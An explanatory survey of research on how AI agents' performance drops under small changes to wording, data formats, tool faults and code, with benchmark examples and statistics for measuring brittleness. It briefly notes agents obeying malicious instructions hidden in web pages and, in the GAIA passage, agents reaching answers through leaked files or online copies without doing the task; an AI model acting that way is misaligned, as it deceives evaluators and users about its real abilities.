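# Brittleness of AI agents under small changes in their inputs, and what agent benchmarks show about generality and adaptability

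## What brittleness is, and how it differs from ordinary failure

An AI agent is brittle when a small change to a task, one that leaves the task solvable, makes its performance much worse. For example, a customer-service agent may correctly move a passenger to a later flight, then mishandle the same request when it is worded slightly differently. Brittleness matters because developers mostly test agents on fixed sets of tasks, called benchmarks, while the users, databases and software around a working agent keep changing. A high benchmark score may therefore reflect either a skill that carries over to new situations or a routine that works only under test conditions. The problem is older than today's agents, and it was unusually clear in neural networks trained to play video games.

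### Breakout with a raised paddle

In the Atari game Breakout, the player slides a paddle along the bottom of the screen to bounce a ball into rows of bricks. Breaking a brick earns points and missing the ball loses them. Kansky, Silver and colleagues (*Schema Networks*, 2017) trained a network on the standard game with A3C, then a leading method of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error, with points as the reward). They then tested the network on altered versions of the game without further training. In one version, they moved the paddle up a few pixels and left the ball, bricks and controls unchanged.

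On that version the network averaged 0.60 points per game, with a standard deviation of about 20, so scores varied widely from game to game. A second A3C network, which received extra data marking where the paddle, ball, bricks and walls were, averaged 11.10. The team's own program, the Schema Network, learns cause-and-effect rules about objects and uses them to plan, and it averaged 41.42.

The paper gives no score for A3C on the standard game, so readers can't calculate from it how far A3C's score fell. *General Game Playing With Schema Networks* (2017), a post by the team's company, Vicarious, states that the same agent had "achieved expert scores on the original game", but Vicarious was promoting a rival method and had an interest in the contrast. The post does give before-and-after scores for a version of Space Invaders. When the team raised the bunkers by 3%, A3C's average fell from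 44.2 to 34.5, while the Schema Network's fell only from 46.5 to 45.4.

Vicarious attributed the failure to A3C learning a mapping from pixel patterns to moves. In the standard game, where the paddle stays at one height, a network that relies on exact pixel patterns can score as well as one that tracks the ball relative to the paddle, but it can do worse when the paddle is at a different height.

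The network in this older study learned one game from scratch, whereas a current agent starts from a language model with very broad training. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) found that game-playing networks still had the weakness. The networks' performance dropped sharply when Atari games were simplified, while most people improved. Neither study tested language-model agents, so those agents need to be tested separately.

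### Agents, harnesses and distribution shift

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tests modern agents in a simulated airline with 500 customers, 300 flights and 2,000 reservations. The agent receives a written company policy and 13 tools, six of which can change the airline's records. A second language model plays the customer. In one task the customer wants to change a basic economy flight, which the policy forbids, so the agent has to decline and offer to cancel and rebook instead. At the end, a program checks whether the database exactly matches the one correct final state and whether the agent gave the customer the necessary information.

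Here, an agent is a language model that acts in steps, calling a tool, reading the result and choosing the next action until it finishes. The model only produces text. The software around it, called the harness or scaffold, supplies the policy and the conversation so far, carries out the tool calls and returns the results. Usage varies, and Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) describes how such terms blur. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from the developer of Claude, points out that any test of "an agent" tests the model and the harness together. Brittleness can therefore come from either part. For example, if a harness cuts off long tool results and a booking system starts returning a few extra fields, the model could stop seeing the departure time.

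The training distribution is the range of inputs on which developers trained or tuned a system, along with how often each kind occurred. For the Breakout network, it was screens with the paddle at one height. For the airline agent, it includes an enormous body of text, practice at using tools, and the sample requests the airline's engineers tried while adjusting its instructions. Distribution shift is any difference between those inputs and the ones the system meets later. Customers can cause it. *Learning to Act under Noise* (2026) describes real interactions as noisier, vaguer and more changeable than curated test settings. The airline can also cause it by replacing its booking software or starting to write dates with the day first.

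Outsiders rarely know what a language model's training data contained, so they often cannot establish that an input is new to the model. They can instead take a task the agent already performs, make one controlled change, called a perturbation, and compare the results. A perturbation stands in for the changes that occur in real use, and is informative only to the extent that it resembles them.

### Four kinds of failure

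Suppose the airline agent gets a booking change wrong. The same wrong entry in the database could have any of four causes.

In an ordinary failure, the agent lacks the ability to do the task. For example, it may never correctly combine the fare rules with the baggage allowance for a particular membership tier, whoever asks and however they phrase it. An agent can fail this way and still show very little brittleness. Princeton's *τ-bench (airline, clean)* leaderboard, which leaves out faulty tasks and uses 26 of the original 50, includes an agent that completes only 44.6% of them. That agent keeps at least 98% of its score when researchers paraphrase the requests, change the data formats or make tools fail.

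Inconsistency means that results differ between attempts when nothing about the task has changed. Language models usually select words partly at random, and small numerical differences between runs on a server can alter the output even when developers set that randomness to zero. Yao and colleagues measured inconsistency with pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds in all of *k* attempts at the same task. In 2024, OpenAI's GPT-4o completed about 61% of their online-shop tasks on a single attempt, but its pass^8 was only about 25%. Those scores are long out of date, but the pattern has lasted. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 and found that agents able to solve a task often did not solve it on every attempt. Consistency is not always good, since an agent that fails a task five times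 out of five is also consistent. Inconsistency also makes brittleness harder to measure, because an agent that fails once after a paraphrase might have failed on the original wording too.

Brittleness is a loss of performance caused by a change in the input itself. A brittle agent handles "change my reservation to a later flight on Tuesday" on nearly every attempt but often mishandles "put me on a later plane on Tuesday", which means the same thing. Rabanser and colleagues give the pair "cancel my subscription" and "end my plan". In their tests, most models performed well when tools timed out or returned errors, but sensitivity to paraphrase varied widely between models, with modest improvement in the newest ones. This is counterintuitive, as they note, because one would expect a broken tool to be the harder problem.

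An agent may also lack adaptability, the ability to learn the rules of a new or altered situation while acting in it. For example, the booking tool might begin to reject every change made within three hours of departure and return an unexplained error code. A human clerk would probably try a few other bookings and work out the pattern. An agent without adaptability might repeat the same call until it runs out of steps. A test of adaptability requires the agent to discover some of the information it needs by acting, whereas in a test of brittleness, such as a paraphrased instruction, it already has all of that information.

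*From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents* (Pezeshkpour and Hruschka, 2026) tests this with a small grid game. The player collects three keys and leaves through a door, but some tiles have undisclosed effects, and the reliability of the player's moves can change partway through. The best of five models won half of its games on the smallest grid. Some agents kept an early guess about the hidden rules and did not adjust after a change. *StressWeb* (2026), a test of agents that operate websites, reports a similar problem. Performance fell most when the meaning of an action changed, and some agents stopped sooner than on the unaltered site, apparently after settling on a wrong guess.

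Generality is the range of tasks and settings in which a system performs well. It is distinct from robustness and does not guarantee it. The Schema Network withstood several changes to Breakout, but it needed a ready-made list of the objects on the screen and worked only in simple, predictable games. A language-model agent, by contrast, can be competent at flight bookings, programming and legal research but fail easily when any of these tasks changes slightly.

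### What makes a change small

A change can be small to a human reader, small in the number of characters or pixels it affects, or small in its effect on the correct solution. A change that is small by one of these measures is often large by another.

| Change | To a human reader | In characters or pixels | In its effect on the correct solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| One digit of a reservation number | Easy to miss | One character | Large: the agent must now alter a different booking |
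| "Cancel my subscription" becomes "end my plan" | Same request | Most of the text | None |
| The booking system returns the same fields in a new order | Trivial | Much of the text moves | None |
| A tool's description becomes false | Easy to miss | Perhaps a few words | Same final result, but the agent must see past the error |
| The Breakout paddle sits slightly higher | Slight | A few pixels | Slight: same aim, earlier timing |

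The reservation number shows why a tester must first check whether a change alters the correct solution. The τ-bench grader accepts only a database that exactly matches the correct one. If a tester changes a digit in the customer's request, the old answer becomes wrong and the agent should act differently. A tester who forgot to update the answer key would fail an agent that adapted correctly, pass one that carried on as before, and might report the better agent as brittle.

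The amount of altered text does not predict how much success falls, either. In *AgentPerturb*, Xu, Han and colleagues (2026) changed the information that agents receive about their tools, and found that rewriting a tool's description reduced success about four times as much as adding or removing a tool. Their explanation is that a tool with a false description still runs without an error, so the agent gets no sign that anything is wrong. This is a less clear case of brittleness than failing after a paraphrase, however, because a careful person who trusted the description could also be misled.

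Even the raised paddle in Breakout could fairly be called a slightly new task. Kansky and colleagues acknowledge that their altered games can call for different play, and the ball does reach a higher paddle sooner. But the physics and controls are the same, and the authors expect any human player to adjust without trouble, though they did not test people. Another version, with a wall across the middle of the screen, is a weaker example because it forces the player to aim differently.

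All of these changes could arise by accident. Rabanser and colleagues do not measure deliberate attacks, which are a separate question. Testing ordinary variation means estimating how often an agent fails on the inputs it is likely to receive, whereas an attacker searches for one input that works. An agent could handle every normal phrasing of a flight change and still obey a malicious instruction hidden in a web page, so a good result on paraphrases is weak evidence of security.

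### Why one success rate cannot reveal brittleness

Telling a brittle agent from a mediocre one requires separate success rates for original and altered tasks. The rate on original tasks alone does not show how the agent performs on altered ones, and a combined rate can hide the difference. If half the tasks are originals and half are altered, an overall score of 60% could come from a mediocre agent that scores 60% on both halves, or from a brittle one that scores 100% on the originals and 20% on the altered tasks.

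Xu and colleagues gave ten models 25 office tasks from banking, consulting and law, then 12 altered versions of each task with information removed, added or falsified. Tencent's Hunyuan-3-High and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max both scored 64.0 on the original tasks. On the altered ones, Hunyuan scored 54.1 and Qwen 36.4, relative losses of 15.5% and 43.1%. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had the highest original score, 88.0, but dropped to 47.0, falling from first place to seventh. The sample of tasks is small and some of the edits are larger than a paraphrase, so the exact scores matter less than the change in ranking.

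General capability does not reliably predict how much a model loses either. The more capable models in the study tended to lose less, but with only ten models the trend was not statistically significant. DeepSeek-V4-Pro and V4-Flash score one point apart on a general capability index, but they lost 4.4% and 46.6% respectively on these office tasks.

An average over different kinds of change can also hide where an agent is brittle. On the Princeton leaderboard, two agents with success rates of 73.8% and 72.3% have the same overall robustness score, 0.93. The first keeps 83% of its success rate when the data formats change and 97% when the customer's wording changes. For the second, the figures are 100% and 85%. An airline about to replace its booking system would have reason to prefer the second agent, while one whose customers phrase requests unpredictably would have reason to prefer the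 first.

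## Building a fair comparison between a task and its altered version

To test brittleness fairly, the tester chooses what to change, makes the change, checks that the task is still solvable and the grading still valid, runs the agent on both versions several times, and compares the results task by task. A mistake at any step can make the agent look brittle when it isn't, or hide brittleness that is there.

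### Choosing and making the change

The change should resemble what the agent will meet in use. An airline about to replace its booking software, for example, will learn more from renamed data fields than from misspelled requests. Everything else has to stay fixed, including the model version, the harness, the written policy and the simulated customer. If the developer updates the model between the two sets of runs, the tester can't separate the effect of the update from the effect of the change to the task.

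Changing only one part of a task takes some care when the test is a conversation. The simulated customer in τ-bench writes its messages as the conversation unfolds, so if a tester rewords only the first request, the later messages may return to the usual style. Rabanser and colleagues therefore told the simulated customer to use the new style throughout. When they renamed a tool's inputs, for example from "reservation_id" to "reservationId", their software converted the agent's calls back to the old names before running them. The agent saw new input names, but the database and the answer key stayed the same.

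Rewording can also change how hard a task is. Rabanser and colleagues had GPT-4o write five paraphrases of each task in the style of casual typing. One sample question is about the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. A sample paraphrase already mentions France and Paris, so the agent no longer has to work out either. A paraphrase like this could hide brittleness. In an airline sample, a customer with three checked bags becomes a customer with three bags in total, which could include hand luggage. This change could make a sensible agent look brittle. Both examples are illustrations from an appendix and don't show how common such slips were in the actual tests.

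### Checking the task and the answer key

Someone has to confirm that the altered task still has the same correct answer, or update the answer key. When the tester removes information, as Xu and colleagues did with their office tasks, someone must also check that the agent can recover it another way.

Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) checked their alterations unusually thoroughly in *Brittlebench*, a study led by Meta. They applied 15 kinds of small change to multiple-choice questions, then examined the four kinds most likely to damage the meaning: typos, deleted words, merged words and split words. Three experts judged a sample, and GPT-5 judged 2,400 altered questions using the same instructions. GPT-5 found five that had lost information needed for the answer, for example because a change broke up a phrase like "greater than". The team also compared the original and altered texts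 using a language model's numerical representations of them, and found an average similarity of 0.962 out of 1. That is weaker evidence, because changing a digit in a reservation number would alter the task but probably leave the similarity high.

The original task needs the same scrutiny. In *SABER*, Cuadron, Yu and colleagues (2025) reviewed τ-bench by hand and found answer keys that broke the airline's policy. In one task, a customer has a delayed flight but does not want to change or cancel it. The policy allows compensation only after a change or cancellation, but the answer key required the agent to send a $150 certificate, so an agent that followed the policy failed. The team also judged 31 of the 50 airline instructions too vague. A typical one has the customer pay with "the credit card" when two are on file and the grader accepts only one.

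The faults capped airline scores at an estimated 70%. On the corrected version, GPT-5's score rose from 45.3% to 78.9% and Claude Sonnet 4's rose from 51.3% to 72.1%, which put GPT-5 ahead.

Rabanser and colleagues cite this review for errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, and they use only the other 26. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, found faults in 25 of the 50: nine tasks contradicted the policy, eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had database or grading errors. Removing those 25 tasks raised the average pass^5 of 13 models from 20.8% to 40.0%.

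Faulty tasks distort a brittleness test. A task that nobody can pass in either version adds a failure to both scores. If half of a benchmark's tasks are like this, an agent that falls from 90% to 70% on the other half appears to fall from 45% to 35%. The drop in percentage points halves, although the relative drop stays at 22%. Vague tasks distort the test more, because they can make an acceptable choice look like brittleness. If a reworded request leads the agent to charge the customer's other credit card, the grader records a failure even though both cards fit the request.

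To find such tasks, Kirgis and colleagues looked for ones that almost every agent failed and ones on which the more capable agents did relatively worse. Language models then reviewed the logs without seeing the recorded grade, and the team checked the results by hand.

Agents can also reach the answers without doing the task. GAIA, the other benchmark in the Princeton study, consists of questions that require browsing the web, reading files and reasoning in several steps. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* describes three leaks that the team has since closed: the answer was in a file the agent could open, folder names revealed which benchmark it was, and websites hosted copies of the questions with their answers. An agent that looks up the answer can pass both versions of a task and seem robust. The team also found that a missing software component had made every task with an Excel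 spreadsheet fail, regardless of the wording.

### Running each version several times

Agents are inconsistent, so a single run of each version is not enough. Rabanser and colleagues ran each task five times. Where a model allowed it, they set the randomness of its word choice to zero. They acknowledge that this may make agents look more consistent than they are in normal use.

Repeated runs also let evaluators calculate pass^k, the chance that an agent solves a task k times in a row. If an agent has an 80% chance of solving a task on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, its pass^5 is 0.8^5, or about 0.33. A customer-service agent that seems good on one attempt would therefore have about a two-in-three chance of mishandling the same request at least once in five attempts.

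That calculation works for one task but not for a benchmark's average. In *How Can Input Reformulation Improve Tool Usage Accuracy* (2025), GPT-4o in a simple harness solved 39.6% of τ-bench's airline tasks on a single attempt and had a pass^5 of 18.0%. If its chance of success had been 39.6% on every task, pass^5 would have been about 1%. The actual figure was much higher because the agent solved some tasks nearly every time.

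To estimate pass^k for one task, Kirgis and colleagues count the successes, *c*, in *n* runs, then divide the number of ways to choose *k* runs from the *c* successes by the number of ways to choose *k* runs from all *n*. With eight successes in ten runs, pass^5 is 56/252, or 0.22. Raising the observed 80% to the fifth power would give 0.33, but this shortcut overstates the true value on average. With only five runs, the pass^5 estimate for a single task is crude because it is 1 if all five runs succeed and 0 otherwise.

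### Comparing the results task by task

Suppose a tester runs 100 tasks once in their original form and once with the requests reworded. The numbers here are invented.

| | Reworded: success | Reworded: failure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Original: success** | 65 | 15 | 80 |
| **Original: failure** | 5 | 15 | 20 |
| **Total** | 70 | 30 | 100 |

The clean score is 80% and the perturbed score is 70%. The ratio of perturbed to clean is 0.875, a relative drop of 12.5%.

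An unpaired test is one way to check whether chance could explain the drop. It treats the scores as if they came from two separate sets of 100 tasks. The overall success rate is 75%, so the standard error of the difference is the square root of 0.75 × 0.25 × 2/100, or about 6.1 percentage points. The 10-point drop is about 1.6 standard errors. If rewording made no difference, a gap at least that large in either direction would occur about 10% of the time, which is too often to rule out chance by the usual 5% standard.

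A paired test uses the fact that both scores come from the same tasks. The exact version of McNemar's test uses only the 20 tasks whose result changed. If rewording has no effect, each of these tasks is equally likely to have changed in either direction, and a split at least as uneven as 15 to 5 would occur about 4% of the time (p ≈ 0.04). The same data now give reasonable evidence of a real drop.

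Pairing helps because some tasks are easy in both wordings and others are hard in both. The unpaired test treats these differences as noise, while the paired test removes them by comparing each task with itself. In this example, pairing cuts the standard error from 6.1 to about 4.4 points. The benefit depends on how closely the two sets of results agree. If they were unrelated, the result would have changed on about 38 tasks instead of 20, and pairing would not have reduced the standard error.

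With several runs per task, the tester can compare each task's success rate in the two versions and test whether the average difference is zero. But repeated runs of one task don't count as separate tasks, so five runs of 26 tasks give 130 results that cover only 26 situations.

### Why the original must be repeated unchanged

The paired test suggests that the reworded tasks were harder on average. It does not show that rewording caused all 15 new failures, because some tasks would have changed result on a second run even without rewording. For a task with success rate *p*, two unchanged runs give different results with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*). An agent that always solves the same 80 tasks and always fails the other 20 would show no changes, while an agent with an 80% chance on every task would show about 32 in 100. Both agents have a clean score of about 80%, so the tester can't predict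 the number of changes from that score alone.

The tester should therefore rerun the original tasks during the same period as the altered ones. Suppose that in this repeat eight tasks go from success to failure and seven go from failure to success. Then roughly half of the 15 failures after rewording would probably have happened anyway, and listing all 15 as "tasks where wording breaks the agent" would be wrong about half the time. If the score on the original tasks also drops ten points in the repeat, the likely cause is an outside change, such as a model update.

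Repeating the original tasks matters most when testers alter only those the agent has just solved, which is a natural way to choose them. In the example, repeating the 80 solved tasks unchanged would produce 72 successes, an apparent drop of 10%.

### The Princeton reliability framework

Rabanser and colleagues treat brittleness as one part of reliability. They take four dimensions of reliability from fields such as aviation and nuclear power, where engineers have long measured how systems fail as well as how often.

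| Dimension | What it covers | How the team measures it |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs agree | Outcomes, the actions taken and their order, and costs across five runs |
| Robustness | Whether performance survives changed conditions | Success with reworded requests, changed formats and failing tools, relative to the original |
| Predictability | Whether the agent's confidence matches its results | The agent rates its confidence from 0 to 100 after each task |
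| Safety | How often the agent breaks rules, and how serious the harm is | A language model reviews the record of each run |

The overall reliability score is the average of the first three dimensions. The team reports safety separately, because a good average could hide a rare but disastrous error.

For each kind of change, robustness is the perturbed score divided by the clean score, with a maximum of 1:

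robustness = min(perturbed score / clean score, 1)

The invented agent above would score 0.875. The formula makes agents with different clean scores easier to compare, but the cap creates a bias. An agent that is not brittle at all will, by luck, do slightly better on the altered tasks in some tests and slightly worse in others. The cap turns every lucky result into exactly 1 and leaves the unlucky ones below 1, so the average falls below 1. With 26 tasks, a 75% chance of success on each and five runs of each version, noise and the cap together lower the expected score to about 0.97. An agent can therefore appear a few points brittle when it is not. The cap also hides real improvements, and at least nine agents on Princeton's leaderboard for the 26 airline tasks score exactly 1.00 for changed formats. Reporting the uncapped difference with its margin of error would avoid both problems. The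 ratio also compares only the two averages, without using the pairing between tasks.

The formula for outcome consistency uses each task's observed success rate, *p*, over the five runs:

consistency = average over tasks of (2*p* − 1)²

A task that the agent solves every time or never scores 1. Four successes in five runs score 0.36, three score 0.04, and an even split, which is possible only with an even number of runs, would score 0. An earlier version of the formula mistakenly gave 0 to every task without five identical results, and the team later corrected it. The scores on the airline leaderboard are whole multiples of 1/26, which suggests that they predate the correction and give the share of tasks with five identical results. If so, the most accurate agent had identical results on 20 of the 26 tasks, and an agent with a 65.4% success rate had them on only 8. For an agent like that,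 comparing a single task with its altered version would be close to useless without also repeating the unchanged task.

### Small gains in reliability over 24 months

The team applied these measures to 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, using 165 GAIA questions and the 26 sound τ-bench tasks. Accuracy rose steadily from the oldest models to the newest, but overall reliability improved only slightly. The reliability gains were moderate on τ-bench and very small on GAIA, where GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors. On the tracker, which combines both benchmarks, accuracy ranges from 16.7% to 80.0%, but reliability only from 0.69 to 0.87.

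Part of that contrast comes from how the score is built. Robustness makes up a third of it and has little room to rise, because every agent on the tracker already scores at least 0.84 there, mostly by coping well with failing tools and changed formats. The separate measures are more informative. Agents became noticeably better at judging their overall chance of success, and newer models broke fewer rules. But consistency improved little, and agents did not reliably become better at telling which tasks they would fail. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, possibly because larger models have more ways to approach a task. The study used one harness for each benchmark, and its models predate the current generation.

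Reliability would not need separate measurement if agents were perfectly accurate, because an agent that always succeeds is consistent by definition and can correctly claim complete confidence. Rabanser and colleagues accept this but argue that current agents are far from perfect on realistic tasks, and that developers keep producing harder benchmarks as agents improve. Two imperfect agents with the same accuracy can differ in ways that matter. If an agent fails the same identifiable tasks each time, its operator can pass those tasks to a person, which isn't possible if it fails different tasks on every run.

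The reply is stronger for robustness than for consistency. An agent with a perfect score on a fixed set of tasks is consistent on that set, but it may still fail reworded versions of those tasks. The objection would hold for robustness only if the agent were also perfect on every variation it might meet, which only tests on altered tasks could show.

### Splitting the variation in scores

In Brittlebench, Romanou and colleagues measured how much of the variation in a model's answers comes from small changes to the questions, rather than how far the average score falls. They tested language models, not agents using tools, on six sets of multiple-choice questions, including MMLU (a broad test of academic knowledge) and GPQA (graduate-level science questions).

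They built a table for each model, with one row per question and one column per version, including the original. Each cell contains 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The total variance of the cells then splits into two parts:

total variance = variance of the questions' average scores + average variance within each question

The variance between questions reflects difficulty, since a model gets some questions right in most versions and others wrong in most versions. The variance within questions, across versions of the same question, reflects brittleness. A question adds nothing to this within-question variance if the model gets every version right or every version wrong, and it adds the most if the model gets half the versions right. The brittleness score is the within-question variance divided by the total variance.

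This method gives a total variance of 0.75 × 0.25, or 0.1875, for the invented table of 100 tasks. Each of the 20 tasks that changed result has a variance of 0.25 and the other 80 have none, so the average within-task variance is 0.05. Brittleness thus accounts for about 27% of the total variance, although the success rate fell by only 10 points. The share of variance is larger than the drop in success rate because it counts changes in both directions, while gains and losses partly cancel in the average score.

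Small changes accounted for roughly half of the variance for most of the models with downloadable weights, and for more than a quarter for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. Average accuracy fell by about 4 points for GPT-5, from 73.97% to 69.95%, and 1.5 points for Claude, from 78.64% to 77.16%, so small changes can account for much of the variance while lowering the average score only slightly. Still, in 63% of cases, a single kind of change altered the ranking of the six downloadable models that the team compared.

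The split can overstate brittleness when the model's answers vary by chance. For the downloadable models, the team read the probability that the model assigned to each answer option, which gives the same result every time. They had to query GPT-5 and Claude over the internet, and with one run per version, chance variation counts toward the brittleness share. In the invented example, the 15 chance changes in the unchanged repeat would produce a brittleness share of 23% without any rewording. Romanou and colleagues give a fuller formula with a third part for variation between runs, but estimating that part requires several runs of every version. Agents need those extra runs because their results vary far more than a probability read from a model.

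## Changing wording, format or code without changing the task

Paraphrasing a request, renaming the fields in a database record or rewriting a program without changing what it does leaves the agent's task the same. If the agent's success rate then falls by more than chance would explain, the agent is at fault, because it still has all the information it needs and the correct answer hasn't changed.

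Software testers call this approach metamorphic testing. They check that two related inputs give suitably related outputs, so they don't have to work out the correct output for every new input. For agents, comparing results usually makes more sense than comparing text. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) treats two task descriptions as equivalent if carrying them out should leave the system in the same final state, such as a calendar containing a particular meeting, regardless of the steps the agent takes or how it words its reply.

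### Paraphrases, data formats and tool faults

Rabanser and colleagues tested paraphrases, altered data formats and failing tools on the same agents, so their study is the most direct comparison of the three. GPT-4o could paraphrase tasks at four strengths, from swapping synonyms to rewriting the text completely. The main results use the casual typing style, with lower case, typos, sentence fragments and abbreviations such as "pls" and "w/".

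For the format test in τ-bench, the team's software changed the records that the airline's tools returned. The field "flight_number" became "flightNumber", a departure time of "14:00:00" became "2:00 PM", "confirmed" became "CONFIRMED", and the whole record moved inside an extra layer of data. In GAIA, the software also changed the question, for example by writing dates out in words and adding "please" and "thank you", so the GAIA format test is partly a test of wording.

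In the fault test, each tool call had a 20% chance of triggering a fault. Timeouts made up 30% of the faults, server errors 25%, rate limits 20% and network errors 15%. The rest were incomplete, unreadable or empty responses.

Princeton's tracker gives a robustness score for each of 15 agents, combining both benchmarks. A score of 1 means no loss.

| Change | Median score | Range | Agents scoring at least 0.95 |
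|---|---|---|---|
| Tool faults | 1.00 | 0.81–1.00 | 12 of 15 |
| Changed formats | 0.96 | 0.82–1.00 | 9 of 15 |
| Paraphrases | 0.87 | 0.76–0.96 | 2 of 15 |

The paraphrase score was the lowest of the three for 13 of the 15 agents. The most accurate agent, with a success rate of 80.0%, scored 1.00 for faults and formats but 0.90 for paraphrases. The ranges in the table are about equally wide, but three agents account for most of the spread in fault scores, while paraphrase scores vary throughout their range. Two agents with nearly the same accuracy, 52.8% and 50.3%, had the lowest and highest paraphrase scores, 0.76 and 0.96.

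Rabanser and colleagues find this pattern counterintuitive, since a paraphrase leaves the agent with the same information and tools. It may occur because a failed tool usually returns an error message, whereas an agent that misreads a request gets no sign of its mistake.

The fault test was also milder than it sounds. In the published pseudocode, the software that creates a fault also retries the call up to three times before the agent sees an error. The retries succeed with probabilities of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, so all three fail with probability 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3, or 0.105. At a fault rate of 20%, the agent would therefore see an error on only 0.2 × 0.105, or about 2%, of its calls. In a task with ten tool calls, it would have about a 19% chance of seeing any error. If the experiment ran as the pseudocode describes, the high scores on the fault test are weak evidence that agents cope well with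 unreliable tools.

The losses under paraphrase also depended on the benchmark, with most of the leading models losing little on τ-bench but several dropping sharply on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that the airline's tools allow only a few valid sequences of actions, so a slight misreading does limited damage. On GAIA, an agent that reads a question a little differently may start a different web search and drift further from the answer at each step. Grading may also contribute, because GAIA requires a nearly exact match with a short answer. A paraphrase that blurred an instruction about the answer's format could therefore turn a correct result into a failure. The team's automatic filter, which removed paraphrases shorter than ten characters, would not catch this error.

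The team that reported the high scores for changed formats notes that its tests did not include larger changes that deployed agents meet, such as a new version of a booking system's interface. Training on particular tools may also make agents more sensitive to the tools' names. *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?* (2026) reports tests in which individual tools were renamed. Some changes only added a word, as when "search_map_coordinates" became "search_for_map_coordinates", while others replaced the whole name with synonyms. In one set of results, fine-tuning (further training on examples of the task) raised a model's accuracy with the original names from about 29% to 81%. Renaming a tool that looks up adult ticket prices did not reduce accuracy before this training, but cut it by 12% afterwards. In contrast, the loss from renaming the map tool shrank from 18% to 10%. The price tool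 results still show that an agent can become much better at a task while coming to depend on a tool name that has no bearing on the task.

### Changed words and changed layout

In *AgentDiff*, Zhang and Guo (2026) also found that wording matters more than presentation, using different tasks and a different measure. They made about 11,150 variants of 1,530 questions from GSM8K and MATH, two sets of maths problems, and HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from more than one article. Some variants changed the words, through paraphrases or synonyms. Others changed only the presentation, by reordering the material, altering its formatting or adding irrelevant details. Zhang and Guo gave the variants to agents built on ten language models. Some agents reasoned in writing and then answered, while others alternated between reasoning and using tools.

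Zhang and Guo compared changes in wording with changes in presentation. They matched the two groups for severity, because a heavy paraphrase would affect agents more than a few extra spaces would. After matching, agents changed their answers 19.69 percentage points more often when the wording changed than when the presentation did.

That figure is an average over 68 cells, each a combination of one model, one benchmark and one harness. An earlier abstract of the study, *When Do LLM Agents Treat Surface Noise Differently from Semantic Noise?*, reports that the gap was positive in 64 of the 68 cells, with a *t* statistic of 9.58. Since *t* is the average gap divided by its standard error, the standard error is about 2.1 points, and multiplying that by the square root of 68 gives a standard deviation between cells of about 17 points. The direction of the effect is clear, but its size varied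 greatly between setups. The cells also share models and questions, so they provide less information than 68 independent experiments would.

A changed answer is not necessarily worse, since an agent may go from a wrong answer to a right one. Paraphrasing a maths problem is also more likely to change its meaning than reordering its facts, which leaves every word intact. If a paraphrase turns "at least three" into "more than three", for example, an agent is right to give a new answer. Paraphrases that were not quite equivalent could therefore account for part of the gap. The Princeton paraphrases may have the same flaw, so the agreement between the two studies is less conclusive than it would be if people had checked every rewrite.

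### Rewriting code so that it behaves the same

Code allows a stricter test, because testers can run a program before and after a rewrite and compare what it does. In *Programmable Distributions of Semantics-Preserving Variants for Evaluating Code Agents*, Mahmud, Gupta and colleagues (2026) used this to test agents that repair software. They took tasks from SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro, two benchmarks built from real problems in software projects. The agent receives a project's code and a description of the problem, and must edit the code so that a set of tests passes. The researchers rewrote parts of the code before the agent saw it, but did not change the description or the tests.

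They used 14 kinds of rewrite. One swaps the two branches of a condition, as in this invented example:

```python
# Original
if order.paid:
    ship(order)
else:
    hold(order)

# Rewritten
if not (order.paid):
    hold(order)
else:
    ship(order)
```

Both versions ship paid orders and hold unpaid ones. Other rewrites rename local variables or restructure loops, as a developer might. Some are less natural, such as splitting a piece of text in two or wrapping code in a condition that is always true. Two kinds of rewrite add decoys by inserting a term from the problem description into code that has no effect, so an agent that searches for the term also finds irrelevant code. These decoys are harder to call natural variation, although real projects do contain unused code.

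A rewrite that looks harmless can change what code does. For example, swapping the terms in *a* + *b* makes no difference if they are numbers, but it changes the result if they are pieces of text. The team's software swapped terms only where it could work out that this was safe. To check the rewrites, the team applied each kind at every eligible place in three projects with about 43,000 tests in total, and every test gave the same result as before. They also ran each altered task's own tests before giving the task to an agent. These checks are strong evidence that the rewrites preserve behaviour, but not proof, because tests do not cover everything a program can do.

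For each altered version, the software chose three of the 14 kinds of rewrite at random and applied them to 70% of the eligible places in the selected files, which always included the files the agent would need to edit. In a typical version, the rewrites targeted 7% to 8% of the lines of code.

The team tested four models: Qwen 3.6-27B, MiniMax M2.5, Kimi K2.5 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each ran in two harnesses, mini-SWE agent and OpenCode. Mini-SWE agent gives the model only a command line, while OpenCode offers many tools and can pass parts of the work to subagents. With two benchmarks, this made 16 configurations. The team used 54 tasks, and in each configuration ran the agent 20 times on the original task and once on each of 20 altered versions, for a total of 17,280 runs.

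Running each altered version only once may seem careless when agents are so inconsistent, but it gives the most precise estimate of the average drop. With a budget of *R* runs on altered versions and *K* runs for each version, the variance of the estimated success rate is

(*K*σ² + ν) / *R*

where σ² is the variance in difficulty between versions and ν is the average variance from chance within a version. The variance is smallest when *K* is 1, so each run is best spent on a new version. The disadvantage is that the results can't show which particular rewrites did the damage.

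#### Small average drops and unstable rankings

The average drops were small, as the results for the four models combined show.

| Benchmark | Harness | Success on original code | Average drop (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | mini-SWE agent | 89.05% | 1.25 |
| SWE-bench Verified | OpenCode | 81.20% | 1.65 |
| SWE-bench Pro | mini-SWE agent | 76.35% | 1.88 |
| SWE-bench Pro | OpenCode | 79.33% | 3.65 |

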